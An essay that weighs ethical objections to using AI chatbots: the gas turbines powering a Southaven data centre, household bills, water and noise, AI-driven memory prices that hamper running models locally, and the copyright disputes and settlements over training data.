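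Either way, the plant emits several times more than it needs to. Mississippi has permitted a permanent plant of 41 turbines on the site, and Gauld and colleagues calculate that these could emit only about 47 kg an hour in total. The permanent turbines must have a device that removes most of the NOx by passing the exhaust over a catalyst. Temporary turbines don't need one, and those without it produced 78% of the fleet's electricity but 98% of its NOx. Qiang and colleagues find that the device would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost over a new turbine's 30-year working life. It would not pay for itself over one temporary stay, so rules that treat each stay separately give a company no reason to fit it.

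The permanent plant is also disputed. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, released a study that predicts tens of millions of dollars in health damages. At a public hearing reported by the Memphis Flyer, an official of the Mississippi regulator replied that the plant could meet every state and federal air standard. Both could be true, since particles do some harm below the legal limit. Earlier, in The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*, Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis concluded that xAI's turbines do not threaten local air. His conclusion carries less weight here because it holds only if the company's own emissions figures are accurate, and because he describes a site surrounded by vacant land.

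The courts have not decided whether xAI broke the law. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary had built and run 27 turbines without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. In October the judge refused the US Justice Department's request to dismiss the case (Jones 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*), and xAI's own request later failed too (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had repeated in January that such turbines need permits.

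Southaven is an extreme case, and it is unclear whether other companies will copy it. Developers are planning 189 gigawatts of gas power for American data centres, according to Qiang and colleagues. That is more than a hundred times the capacity at Southaven. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas power to be supplying data centres worldwide by 2030, because turbines are scarce and only about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land.

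### Bills, water and noise

Data centres could raise or lower household electricity bills. Power stations and cables cost about the same whether people use them a lot or a little, so a large, steady customer can lower the average price by sharing those costs. Data centres are fairly steady, with average demand at 75 to 90% of their own peak. But they add demand quickly, and if the grid has no spare capacity, somebody has to pay for new power stations and lines. The IEA explains that they also tend to reserve more capacity than they use, so the grid operator may build too much and spread the cost over everyone's bills.

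Kauf compares price changes between 2019 and 2024 with growth in demand in American states, European countries and parts of Asia, and concludes that growth does not necessarily bring higher prices. This is a useful check on the claim that data centres always push up bills, but it does not show how they affect bills now, because the comparison ends before AI-focused centres grew by half in a single year.

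Some regulators and power companies are acting as if the risk is real. Virginia has approved a separate tariff for very large, steady customers from January 2027, with minimum charges and exit fees, and Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres about double what large customers pay now. The IEA describes both in its discussion of how to share grid costs fairly, but neither is evidence of how much any household has already paid. Sudden demand can also strain the power supply. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked to connect 16 gigawatts of data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts to keep the system reliable.

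Data centres' water use matters most where water is scarce, and companies are building in dry places, including Arizona. Many centres cool their servers by evaporating water, which saves electricity. At Google's average of 1.15 litres for each kWh its computers use, a site with 100 megawatts of computers would evaporate about 2.8 million litres a day, equal to the total water footprint of some 1,700 Americans. That might be noticeable in a town already rationing water, but hardly in one with plenty. A company-wide average does not show which sites are in towns short of water, and users often cannot find out which site answers their requests.

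For noise, Southaven is again the clearest case, though the evidence is descriptive rather than measured. Gaffney compares the sound to an aeroplane that takes off and never leaves, and reports that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. Taylor Logsdon's children say it keeps them awake, and she does not think the family could afford to move from the $79,000 house she bought nearby about eleven years ago. People have also blamed data centres for infrasound, which is too low to hear. Masley dismisses that complaint as fake, but his objection does not apply to the audible drone.

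### How defenders reply

Masley calls the alarm over local impacts "just a panic". He attributes it to what he calls the environmental paradox of data centres, which put an unusually large, concentrated demand on a local grid but are a small and efficient part of the world's energy use. He thinks people should compare a data centre with a factory rather than with their own household. He argues that treating it as special because it is new makes people overlook much larger sources of pollution that were already there.

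That is a good answer to someone who quotes a centre's water use in millions of litres without comparing it to anything. It doesn't work for Southaven, because the plant there stands out when compared with other places. A steelworks that ran dozens of gas turbines without catalysts beside a residential neighbourhood would deserve the same complaint. Still, his point limits what the case can prove, because the pollution comes from one company's decision to generate power in this way, and a data centre connected to a clean grid would not cause it. A person who objects to the plant has a reason not to use Grok, but the objection applies to other models only if their developers rent computing from SpaceXAI or power their own centres in the same way.

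Masley also lists findings that would change his mind about AI and the environment. The first would be that using AI raises people's individual footprints. He can safely say that chat doesn't, but Hausfather's estimate for heavy use of agents comes close to the evidence Masley asks for.

The companies defend themselves largely by pointing to the clean power they buy. Technology firms signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, and data-centre companies' renewable contracts now equal almost half of the sector's consumption, according to the IEA. But the power they pay for does not necessarily reach the data centres. The companies have also signed conditional deals for up to 45 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors, but the first reactors will not run until about 2030, and until then much of the growth in the data centres' electricity use will depend on gas.

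Defenders also argue that AI could cut emissions elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy use and roughly four times what it expects data centres to consume in 2030. This scenario assumes that companies overcome a shortage of skills and data. In the agency's economic model, faster growth from AI could also raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving. The IEA's examples are mostly specialised systems, such as one that forecasts wind power in Chile and another that predicts the temperature of Brazilian blast furnaces, so they are not evidence that drafting emails with a chatbot is good for the climate. In *AI and greener choices*, Hidde, the web developer who avoids writing with AI, warns against a "bait and switch" in which companies use the small footprint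 of older kinds of AI to make generative AI look clean.

### What a personal footprint leaves out

Some critics reject per-person emissions figures, even accurate ones. They argue that dividing an industry's emissions among its customers turns the decisions of a few companies into a matter of personal virtue, a way of thinking that big polluters have long encouraged. In their view, sensible climate policy deals with power grids, taxes, laws and whole industries, and doesn't blame shoppers for buying plastic when everything on the shelf is wrapped in it. They wouldn't single out a chat message for blame, but they also don't think its small emissions excuse the industry.

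The figures support part of this. A company's total emissions can rise even if it truthfully reports that each request uses less energy every year. Google's total emissions rose by 13% in 2023, which the company attributed mainly to data centres and its supply chain. The effect on the climate depends on total emissions, and the company alone decides how quickly and where to build and what fuel to burn.

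Schütze (2024), in *The impacts of AI futurism*, argues that AI damages the climate in ways beyond its electricity use. He thinks the ideology behind AI keeps society fixated on technological progress, and that this fixation is linked to the climate crisis. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this effect, or how much of it to blame on chatbots.

But if a personal footprint is the wrong measure, it is also the wrong reason to give up ChatGPT. The criticism is then about a company's choices rather than the electricity a request uses, so resource use becomes a weaker link between users and the harm. Anyone who wants to connect a user to the turbines at Southaven has to do it through the money the user pays, the data they supply or the approval their use signals. Masley agrees with the critics that people should judge the industry as a whole, but he thinks that, judged that way, computing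 is one of the last places to look for savings.

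## Does demand for frontier models make it harder to run local ones?

A local model doesn't send its developer money or conversations, so some people who object to AI companies, including Bowman, are happy to use one. The complaint is that AI companies buy so much memory and so many graphics chips that people who would run a model themselves can't afford the hardware and have to rent one instead.

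The claim about prices is largely true, but it is much less obvious that paying more for a scarce good wrongs the other people who wanted it.

### Why data centres and home computers compete

A computer that runs a model has to hold the model's parameters in fast memory. Home computers use DRAM (the "RAM" in a laptop's specifications), and graphics cards use a faster type called GDDR. Data centres need DRAM for their servers, and their AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply of all three. When they switch a production line to server memory, it stops making memory for laptops.

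Memory makers have reassigned a lot of capacity. The market analysts TrendForce find that makers keep moving their most advanced production to server memory and that supply for PCs may shrink in 2027 (summarised in 蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*). This shift also limits output of GDDR7, the memory in the newest graphics cards, while most of the demand for GDDR7 comes from AI chips. Makers are phasing out the older GDDR6 too, just as some PC brands are going back to it to save money.

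Micron went furthest, announcing in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer brand of memory and drives. Micron (2025) said it wanted to improve supply to "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron is killing Crucial SSDs and memory in AI pivot*, the capacity is going to HBM, server memory and drives for businesses.

New factories take years to build, so supply can't catch up quickly. La Rocco's *Speicherkrise* reports that IDC, another market-research firm, expects no clear relief before the second half of 2028. Even then, the new capacity will probably go first to AI and server customers, because they are more profitable. Long-term contracts and orders reserved by the AI industry already take up about half of the factories' capacity.

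Sales forecasts suggest that ordinary buyers are not causing the shortage. IDC expects PC shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and by another 11.2% in 2027, and TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) attributes the decline to AI's demand for memory. When prices rise while sales fall, the usual explanation is that less is reaching the market. But these forecasts cover AI data centres of every kind, including those that rank adverts or recommend videos, and do not separate out frontier models.

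### What has happened to prices

Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* compares average American memory prices in August 2025 and August 2026. Its *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* tracks the price of the cheapest new RTX 5090, Nvidia's best graphics card for home computers. Günsch's *Speicherpreise im Check* covers the Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer popular with hobbyists and schools.

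| | Earlier price | Later price | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB of DDR5-6000 memory (average) | $108 (Aug 2025) | $572 (Aug 2026) | 5.3 |
| 64 GB of DDR5-6000 memory (average) | $222 (Aug 2025) | $1,272 (Aug 2026) | 5.7 |
| 128 GB of DDR5-6400 memory (cheapest) | $329 (lowest ever) | $3,399 (Aug 2026) | 10.3 |
| RTX 5090 graphics card (cheapest) | $2,250 (Sept 2025) | $4,999 (Sept 2026) | 2.2 |
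| Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 GB | about $120 (end of 2025) | $385 (Nov 2026) | 3.2 |

Shoppers who look for the lowest prices do better than these averages. Jakobi's *RAM-Preise* (2026) found 32 GB kits from $430 in American shops in December, up from $72 for similar kits before the crisis. Graphics card prices lagged behind memory prices but are now catching up. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% rise in three months, based on the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries.

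Forecasters disagree about how long the memory shortage will last. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast that the contract price of ordinary DRAM will rise another 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. TrendForce then expects prices to settle in late 2027 and fall in 2028, and Jakobi reports that some market observers think a drop of 50 to 75% is possible if orders for AI servers decline. IDC's analysts, Ubrani and Reith (2026), also expect some easing in 2028 but doubt that prices will return to their 2025 level. Micron and the computer maker Dell warn of shortages until 2029 or 2030, though Micron profits when customers believe that the shortage will last, so its warning deserves some suspicion.

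### What a home computer can still run

The memory a model needs depends on how many parameters it has. Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. People who run models at home commonly compress each one to about four bits, or half a byte, with a small loss of quality. At four bits, a model with 20 billion parameters takes about 10 GB, plus some memory for the conversation, and one with a trillion parameters takes about 500 GB.

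The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best hosted ones, but they are also among the largest. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025, already had a trillion parameters. Four of the 128 GB kits in the table would hold a model of that size. They cost about $13,600 in August 2026, compared with $1,300 at the lowest prices on record. An ordinary desktop can't fit four kits, and it would run the model slowly anyway, because a processor reads ordinary memory much more slowly than a graphics card reads its own. Most people who want a model like this therefore have to rent it, though they can often rent it from a company other than the developer.

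Small models are far easier to run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, needs about 16 GB of memory. OpenAI reported that it did about as well on common tests as o3-mini, a hosted model six months older. Later models of similar size have improved on it. A model like this can summarise a document, translate a letter or write a short program. It is a poor substitute for a frontier model on long agent tasks, which also need extra memory to store the task's history.

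So the shortage mainly affects people who need to buy or upgrade a computer, and hardly affects someone who already owns a recent one and wants to run a small model. The extra $464 that a 32 GB memory kit cost in August 2026 would pay for almost two years of a chatbot subscription at $20 a month. Higher memory prices have widened the gap between renting and running a model at home, but renting was usually cheaper before the shortage too, because a data centre shares each chip among many customers while a graphics card at home sits idle for most of the day.

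### Is it wrong to outbid someone?

Economists distinguish two ways a purchase can hurt people who take no part in it. If a factory's customers buy more and its chimney emits more smoke, the neighbours lose clean air and nobody gains what they lost. If a buyer bids up a price, other buyers pay more, but sellers receive the extra money. Economists call this second effect a pecuniary externality, and in a competitive market they don't normally treat it as a market failure, because the higher price encourages makers to produce more. Most people also wouldn't think that a couple who buy a house in a popular town have wronged later buyers by making houses there slightly more expensive.

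By that standard, AI companies have not wronged the hobbyist who can no longer afford an RTX 5090. They are also paying high memory prices themselves. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory makes up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will reach 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending rises by half. Those figures imply that their memory bill will more than double and that they will spend about 9% less on everything else, so they would welcome lower prices.

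The comparison with houses works less well for poor buyers, because an extra fifty dollars matters far more to them than to a cloud company. In 2025, manufacturers shipped 533 million smartphones that cost less than $200. IDC expects that number to fall to about 180 million in 2027. It forecasts a 20.1% fall in all smartphone shipments that year in the Middle East and Africa, compared with 3% in the United States. IDC also blames inflation, weak currencies and expensive credit, so AI is not responsible for the whole drop. Still, the loss of cheap phones seems a more serious harm than anything that has happened to people who want to run models at home, and critics of AI mention it less.

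High memory prices would be wrong if they came from conduct such as hoarding. A company that bought memory to keep it from rivals would be wasting something other people need. The price reports contain no evidence that AI companies are doing this. PC makers are themselves buying ahead because they expect shortages in 2027, and La Rocco reports that unsold devices are piling up in several regions.

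Long-term contracts are harder to judge. A maker with a guaranteed buyer is more willing to pay for a new factory, which eventually helps everyone. But some contracts run until 2031, and IDC thinks phone and PC buyers would see little benefit in the short term even if demand for AI fell. Some contracts also keep prices within a set range, and 蘇 notes that the prices of some server memory have therefore risen more slowly than the market average. Buyers without such contracts are more exposed to the increases. This is unfair in the same way as a bulk discount, which few people think makes a purchase immoral.

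The evidence of market power points to the memory makers. Günsch reports that CXMT, a Chinese newcomer that buyers might have hoped would undercut the others, now has a gross margin of almost 90%. Scarcity alone can produce such a margin, so it doesn't prove collusion. If collusion did come to light, the AI companies would be among its victims. (Whether their own wealth gives them too much power is a separate question.)

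The loss of independence is the best reason to treat this case differently. In *How to use a large language model ethically*, the blogger at neonvagabond.xyz prefers local models partly to avoid supporting the "centralization, surveillance, and landlordization of the economy". AI companies sell access to models while making the hardware people need to run their own more expensive. This is close to outbidding someone for a house and then renting them a room, which the couple who buy a house don't do. People who rely on this access also have to accept the company's prices, rules and record-keeping, and may lose a model when the company withdraws it.

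That gives the complaint some force, but it would have more if companies were buying memory in order to get rid of local models. Nothing suggests that they are, and their demand would be just as high if nobody had ever run a model at home. People can still afford to run small models, and memory prices may well fall within a few years. It is fairer to regard the loss of independence as a bad side effect, which governments might reasonably try to correct, than as a wrong that each customer of an AI company helps to commit.

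### Is a local model the cleaner choice?

A local model keeps the user's data from the AI developer, provided that the software around it sends nothing out. It also ends payments to the developer, but buying a new graphics card means paying Nvidia, which sells the chips that fill the data centres. One RTX 5090 at $4,999 costs as much as 20 years of a $20 subscription. The buyer also bids up the price of scarce memory, which is the same complaint made against frontier models, and then leaves that memory unused for most of the day. A person who thinks it is wrong to raise memory prices for others should run a local model only on a computer they already have.

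The energy a local model uses depends on the machine. A desktop that draws 500 watts and produces 50 tokens a second would take six seconds to write a 300-token answer and use about 0.8 Wh. A laptop that draws 50 watts and produces 15 tokens a second would take 20 seconds and use about 0.3 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues' median for a hosted answer of that length was 0.31 Wh, for much larger models. So the laptop roughly matches the data centre while running a weaker model, and the desktop does worse. The main reason is that data centres process requests in batches, while a home computer usually answers one at a time.

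The blogger at neonvagabond.xyz concedes that data centres are more efficient for models of equal size, and adds that a model too weak for the job can waste energy and time. Both points are sound, but the amounts of energy are tiny either way. Leaving the computer on matters more. A desktop that idles at 60 watts all day uses 1.4 kWh, as much as about 1,700 of the desktop answers above. Someone who runs a model at home does know where the electricity comes from, and can be sure that it doesn't come from a gas turbine in Southaven.

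Local use is a weaker sign of approval than hosted use, because a developer can count how many people download a model but not how often they use it. On the view set out at ionathan.ch, each request adds to the industry's evidence that people want its product, so one download does less harm than a year of daily requests. The download still shows the developer that its release was popular.

Running a model locally doesn't change how it was made. The developers of the leading open-weight models, including OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, also trained them on huge collections of text in large data centres, so critics can make many of the same accusations against them as against the sellers of hosted models. Using a local model on an old laptop answers almost all of the objection that use funds future harm, but it does little for someone who thinks it wrong to benefit from work that a company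 took without permission, because the benefit is the same whoever owns the computer.

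## Were the models built on work taken without permission?

Yes, in the plain sense that developers trained the leading models, both hosted and open-weight, on copyrighted writing, pictures and computer code, mostly without asking the people who made them. It is harder to say whether they broke the law, and two judges who looked at very similar facts disagreed about much of it. Whether they did wrong is a separate question, since a law can allow an injustice or forbid something harmless.

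### How a book becomes training data

Two lawsuits in California forced AI companies to describe how they obtained the works they used. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how books by three authors came to be used in training Claude. Between early 2021 and July 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections. In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put all the files in one digital library, which it meant to keep forever.

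Engineers picked books from the library for each model and copied them again. They made a working copy, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and running headers, then a copy split into tokens and stored as numbers. Training software copied that last version repeatedly while the model learned to predict it. The authors suing Anthropic argued that a finished model also holds compressed copies of their books, and Alsup assumed this was true without deciding it.

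Books are only part of the training data. In the same court's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria describes the data used to train Llama, Meta's open-weight model. About two-thirds of the data for its first two versions came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects copies of websites. The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub (where programmers share code) and two collections of books. Developers value books highly because they are long, consistent and well edited.

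Image generators learn from captioned pictures. One widely used collection, LAION-5B, has nearly five billion pairs of pictures and captions, which programs gathered by crawling the web, as Goetze explains in *AI Art is Theft* (2024). The generator learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can then start from pure noise and turn it into a new picture that fits the user's description.

People who call this theft may have any of four complaints in mind:

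- Consent: developers copied work without asking.
- Piracy: some developers took copies from illegal sources when they could have bought them.
- Reproduction: models sometimes give users recognisable pieces of the works.
- Competition: the output competes with the people whose work trained the model.

Some of these complaints can apply to a developer when others don't. Anthropic paid for the books it scanned, so the piracy complaint doesn't apply to those books. The consent complaint does, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales.

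### Is training fair use?

Most of the American cases depend on fair use, a rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. They are more likely to find a use fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work.

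Alsup and Chhabria ruled two days apart in June 2025. Alsup held that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, and "exceedingly transformative". He reasoned that everyone reads books, remembers them and draws on them when writing, and that it would be unthinkable to charge a reader each time. The authors also argued that Claude would cause an explosion of competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, because copyright law doesn't protect authors from competition.

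Chhabria agreed that training is transformative but thought the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", because a child who learns to write produces a few books in a lifetime, while one person with a model can produce any number with very little effort. He saw the main purpose of copyright as keeping people willing to create, so he gave the most weight to the effect on the market. Under his theory, known as market dilution, large numbers of AI-written books could take readers away from lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson, though probably not from Robert Caro's famous one, even if none of them copied a human-written book. He expected that training on protected work without permission would be illegal in most cases.

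Meta still won, because the thirteen authors who sued had barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it, and Chhabria said he had to decide on the evidence before him. His ruling binds only those thirteen people, and he wrote explicitly that it was not a finding that Meta's training was lawful. The plaintiffs have since asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

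Both judges rejected the argument that training without a licence deprives authors of licence fees. The argument is circular because it assumes that the law entitles authors to charge for that use, which was the question in dispute. Chhabria also rejected the companies' warning that rulings against them would halt the technology. He called it "ridiculous", since businesses that expect to earn billions or trillions of dollars can find a way to pay.

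Alsup's comparison works best for one model and one author, and Chhabria's objection is about scale. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how many readers and clients will switch to AI-written work, and neither judge had evidence about that.

The largest case is in New York, where The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. Other news publishers and groups of authors have also sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had still not ruled on fair use at the start of November. OpenAI had just published extracts from 20 supporting briefs, by librarians, law professors, investors and the US government among others, and mentioned none that supported the newspapers. The government told the judge that training on copyrighted text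 shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organisations answered that the companies want a world in which they can freely copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

### The pirated copies

Alsup allowed Anthropic to scan printed books for its library, because it owned each book and replaced it with a digital copy that it didn't share, but he refused to excuse its downloads of pirated books. Anthropic could have bought these books, and it kept the pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. According to evidence in the case, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had initially wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books properly. Alsup wrote that copyright law has no exception for AI companies, and that buying a book later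 doesn't cancel the earlier theft.

He ordered a trial on the pirated library, but Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that this is about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The judge who gave final approval in July 2026 rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). It is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, but less than two months of Anthropic's revenue around the start of 2026, when the company was earning $10 billion a year. Many of the seven million files were duplicates, and the settlement covers only books whose owners had registered the copyright in the United States in time, which left out many foreign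 authors.

Meta approached several large publishers about paying to use their work and discussed spending up to $100 million, but some never replied and only one named a price. In spring 2023, after staff had taken the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on Library Genesis, a pirate collection it had already downloaded. It then checked that the collection held most of what the publishers were offering and dropped the negotiations.

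Chhabria didn't think this settled the matter against Meta, because calling the downloads piracy assumes they were unlawful, which depends on whether they were fair use. But he thought Meta was wrong to call the source of the books irrelevant, because copying in bad faith may count against a company. Authors can still pursue Meta over its use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload pieces of it to others. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta argues any uploading was part of the same fair use. The first trial over Meta's pirated books, in a case brought by a magazine publisher, will start on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

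Piracy is the best documented of the four complaints and the hardest to excuse. Someone who thinks training on books is harmless doesn't have to defend pirating them, because Anthropic later showed that a developer could buy millions of books.

### Models that repeat what they copied

A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them. The authors suing Anthropic never claimed that Claude had done this with their books, since filters check what users receive. Alsup said such copying would have made it a different case. Meta's expert tried to force Llama to recite the thirteen authors' books and got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks. The authors' expert reached 50 in 60% of her tests with the version of Llama most prone to reciting.

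Song lyrics are a different matter, because they are short and appear on many websites. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided GEMA v. OpenAI, a case brought by Germany's collecting society for songwriters over nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in reply to simple requests. The court found that the model contained copies of the lyrics, and that both these copies and ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. European Union law allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining" (analysing large collections by computer), unless the owner has reserved the right. The court held that this exception covers analysis but doesn't let a company keep the songs inside its model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rather than the users who typed the requests.

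That same month, the High Court in London took nearly the opposite view of what a model is, holding in Getty Images v. Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not itself an infringing copy because it doesn't store the pictures it learned from. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. Each court could be right about its own case, since they were considering different models and one of these had visibly reproduced the works in dispute. Both rulings came from courts of first instance.

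In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York let authors go ahead with a claim that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of novels such as *A Game of Thrones* are too close to the originals. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably isn't. This copying happens when somebody asks a question, so it doesn't depend on what a developer did years ago.

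### Goetze's argument that it is theft

Trystan Goetze, a philosopher who wrote *AI Art is Theft* at Cornell University, sets the law aside and asks what artists mean when they accuse image generators of stealing. A painter whose picture ends up in a training set still has the picture, so they don't mean that someone physically took it. Some mean plagiarism, and image generators do occasionally reproduce a training picture, but too rarely for that to condemn every use. They also imitate living artists on request. Soon after Stable Diffusion came out, users found that adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to a request gave good fantasy scenes, and Rutkowski says interest in his commissioned work has fallen. That wrong depends on what the user asks for, so it can't show that all use is theft either.

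What remains is theft of labour. Goetze builds the argument on the English philosopher John Locke's account of property:

1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that they are entitled to use mixes their labour with them, and so comes to own the result.
3. Artists work with language, ideas, stories and techniques that are open to everyone, so they own what they make.
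4. A developer who trains a model on their work without permission uses something that belongs to them.

Goetze compares the developer to a baker who makes a cake with stolen grain. The baker's own work gives him no right to the cake.

Goetze distinguishes AI training from artists learning from one another's pictures without asking, which the argument might also seem to condemn as theft. Artists have an understanding among themselves. People who post their art know that other artists will learn from it, and most are glad. They had no such understanding with software companies, just as someone who posts a birthday on Facebook for friends to see hasn't agreed that advertisers may use it. Goetze also argues that the competition is unfair, because a human artist studies a limited number of works and paints slowly, while a generator draws on millions and works fast. Large technology companies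 gain, and artists who were already badly paid lose chances to earn, which Goetze calls "suffocating the competition".

The reply about expectations depends on what should happen when a use arises that nobody foresaw. Goetze thinks the company must ask first, and cites Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who point out that it is wrong to copy somebody's notes in secret whatever good comes of it. But notes are private, unlike a picture on a public website. Search engines copied most of the web without asking, and few site owners now mind. The best answer to this is that search engines send visitors to the sites they copy, whereas an image generator gives the artist nothing.

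The point about fairness is sound, but it isn't about theft. A model trained only on paintings long out of copyright could take just as much work from living illustrators. Goetze allows that some generators with smaller training sets, made up of public-domain or permitted work, would escape the charge. But Goetze also thinks royalties wouldn't remedy the injustice, because artists would still lose opportunities. These positions are consistent only if the smaller models compete less with artists.

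Goetze's conclusion extends to ChatGPT, Copilot and any other system whose developer gathered huge amounts of people's work without consent.

### Consent, credit and compensation

Campaigners often ask AI developers for "the three Cs" of consent, credit and compensation. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, trace the phrase to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 for the protection of Indigenous peoples' cultural property. Applied to AI, consent means that people freely and knowingly agree to their work being used for training. Credit means that the developer openly acknowledges their contribution, and compensation means that they are rewarded for it, in money or some other form.

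Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 designers, writers and programmers and concluded that the standard is less straightforward than people often suggest. Credit matters a great deal to creative workers, and some will give up money for it, but nobody has a good way to credit the makers of five billion pictures, because a list that long would not meaningfully acknowledge anyone. Consent is difficult because the company has to ask the right person. Meta found that authors, rather than publishers, generally own the right to license a book for AI training, and no organisation could license that right for all of them together.

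People also disagree about whether payment would be enough. All thirteen authors who sued Meta said they were open to licensing their books for training. The artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who reject generative AI, mostly didn't earn money from their art, but they still believed the models help companies exploit artistic workers. Payment might satisfy the authors, but it wouldn't address much of what these artists object to.

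### Bowman's reply

Bowman thinks the complaint about copyright is "super weird", especially from people who get most of their films from pirate sites. He argues that breaking the law isn't necessarily unethical, and asks who is harmed if he pirates all the *Fast and Furious* films or trains a model that reproduces open-source code. He also thinks copyright does significant harm, because it gives one person a monopoly that lasts for 70 years after their death and the power to pursue anyone who wants to build on their idea.

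That is a good reply to anyone whose entire case is that training was illegal. (Bowman is wrong, at least for the United States, that downloading copyrighted material is no violation. Chhabria cites an appeal court's ruling that it is.) The reply answers Goetze less well, because Bowman looks for people who were harmed, while Goetze holds that using people's work against their wishes disrespects them whether or not it harms them. A reader who thinks it wrong to photograph a friend's diary, even if the friend never finds out, already accepts something like Goetze's view.

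Chhabria gives an answer on Bowman's own terms, since a little-known biographer who loses her readers is worse off. Bowman doubts that training has cost publishers anything, which is an empirical question.

Disliking copyright is also a poor reason to side with the AI companies. People who want weaker copyright generally want ideas to circulate freely, and a company that trains on other people's books but keeps its own model secret doesn't share in return. Developers who publish their models' parameters have a better claim to that freedom. Bowman treats the complaints about electricity, poor output and jobs as complaints about the industry's power, but he doesn't extend this to copyright, where it seems to fit at least as well. Anthropic took seven million books largely for convenience, and it could afford to pay $1.5 billion to settle the lawsuit that followed.

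### What a user inherits

Someone who buys a stolen bicycle keeps its owner from getting it back. Using a model does nothing like that, since the author still has the book and can still sell it. So a person who asks Claude to translate a letter doesn't seem to wrong the novelists in its training data a second time. (It may still be wrong to enjoy the proceeds of somebody else's wrong, but that is a general question about far more than AI.)

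A person who asks for a picture in Rutkowski's style, when they would otherwise have paid him for one, adds to his loss. A reader who has a chatbot fetch and reproduce an article instead of visiting the newspaper's site adds to the newspaper's. Users can avoid these requests and still use the models for other things. They have less control over new training, because developers keep collecting work for the next model and subscriptions help pay for it.

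Whether a company can put things right depends on which complaint the user holds:

| Complaint | Settlement for past piracy | Licence before training | Right to opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No | Yes, if the author agrees as well as the publisher | Partly, for future models |
| Piracy | Yes, for the books it covers | Yes | Only if developers also avoid pirate sites |
| Reproduction | No | Yes, if the licence allows it | Partly, because copies remain elsewhere online |
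| Competition | No | No, though authors share in the profit | Hardly at all |

Since July 2026, a person who avoided Claude because of the pirated books has had less reason to avoid it. They might prefer it to Llama, whose developer is still fighting similar claims. Someone who objected to the lack of consent should find their objection almost unchanged, because the authors received money for the pirated copies but still had no say over the training.

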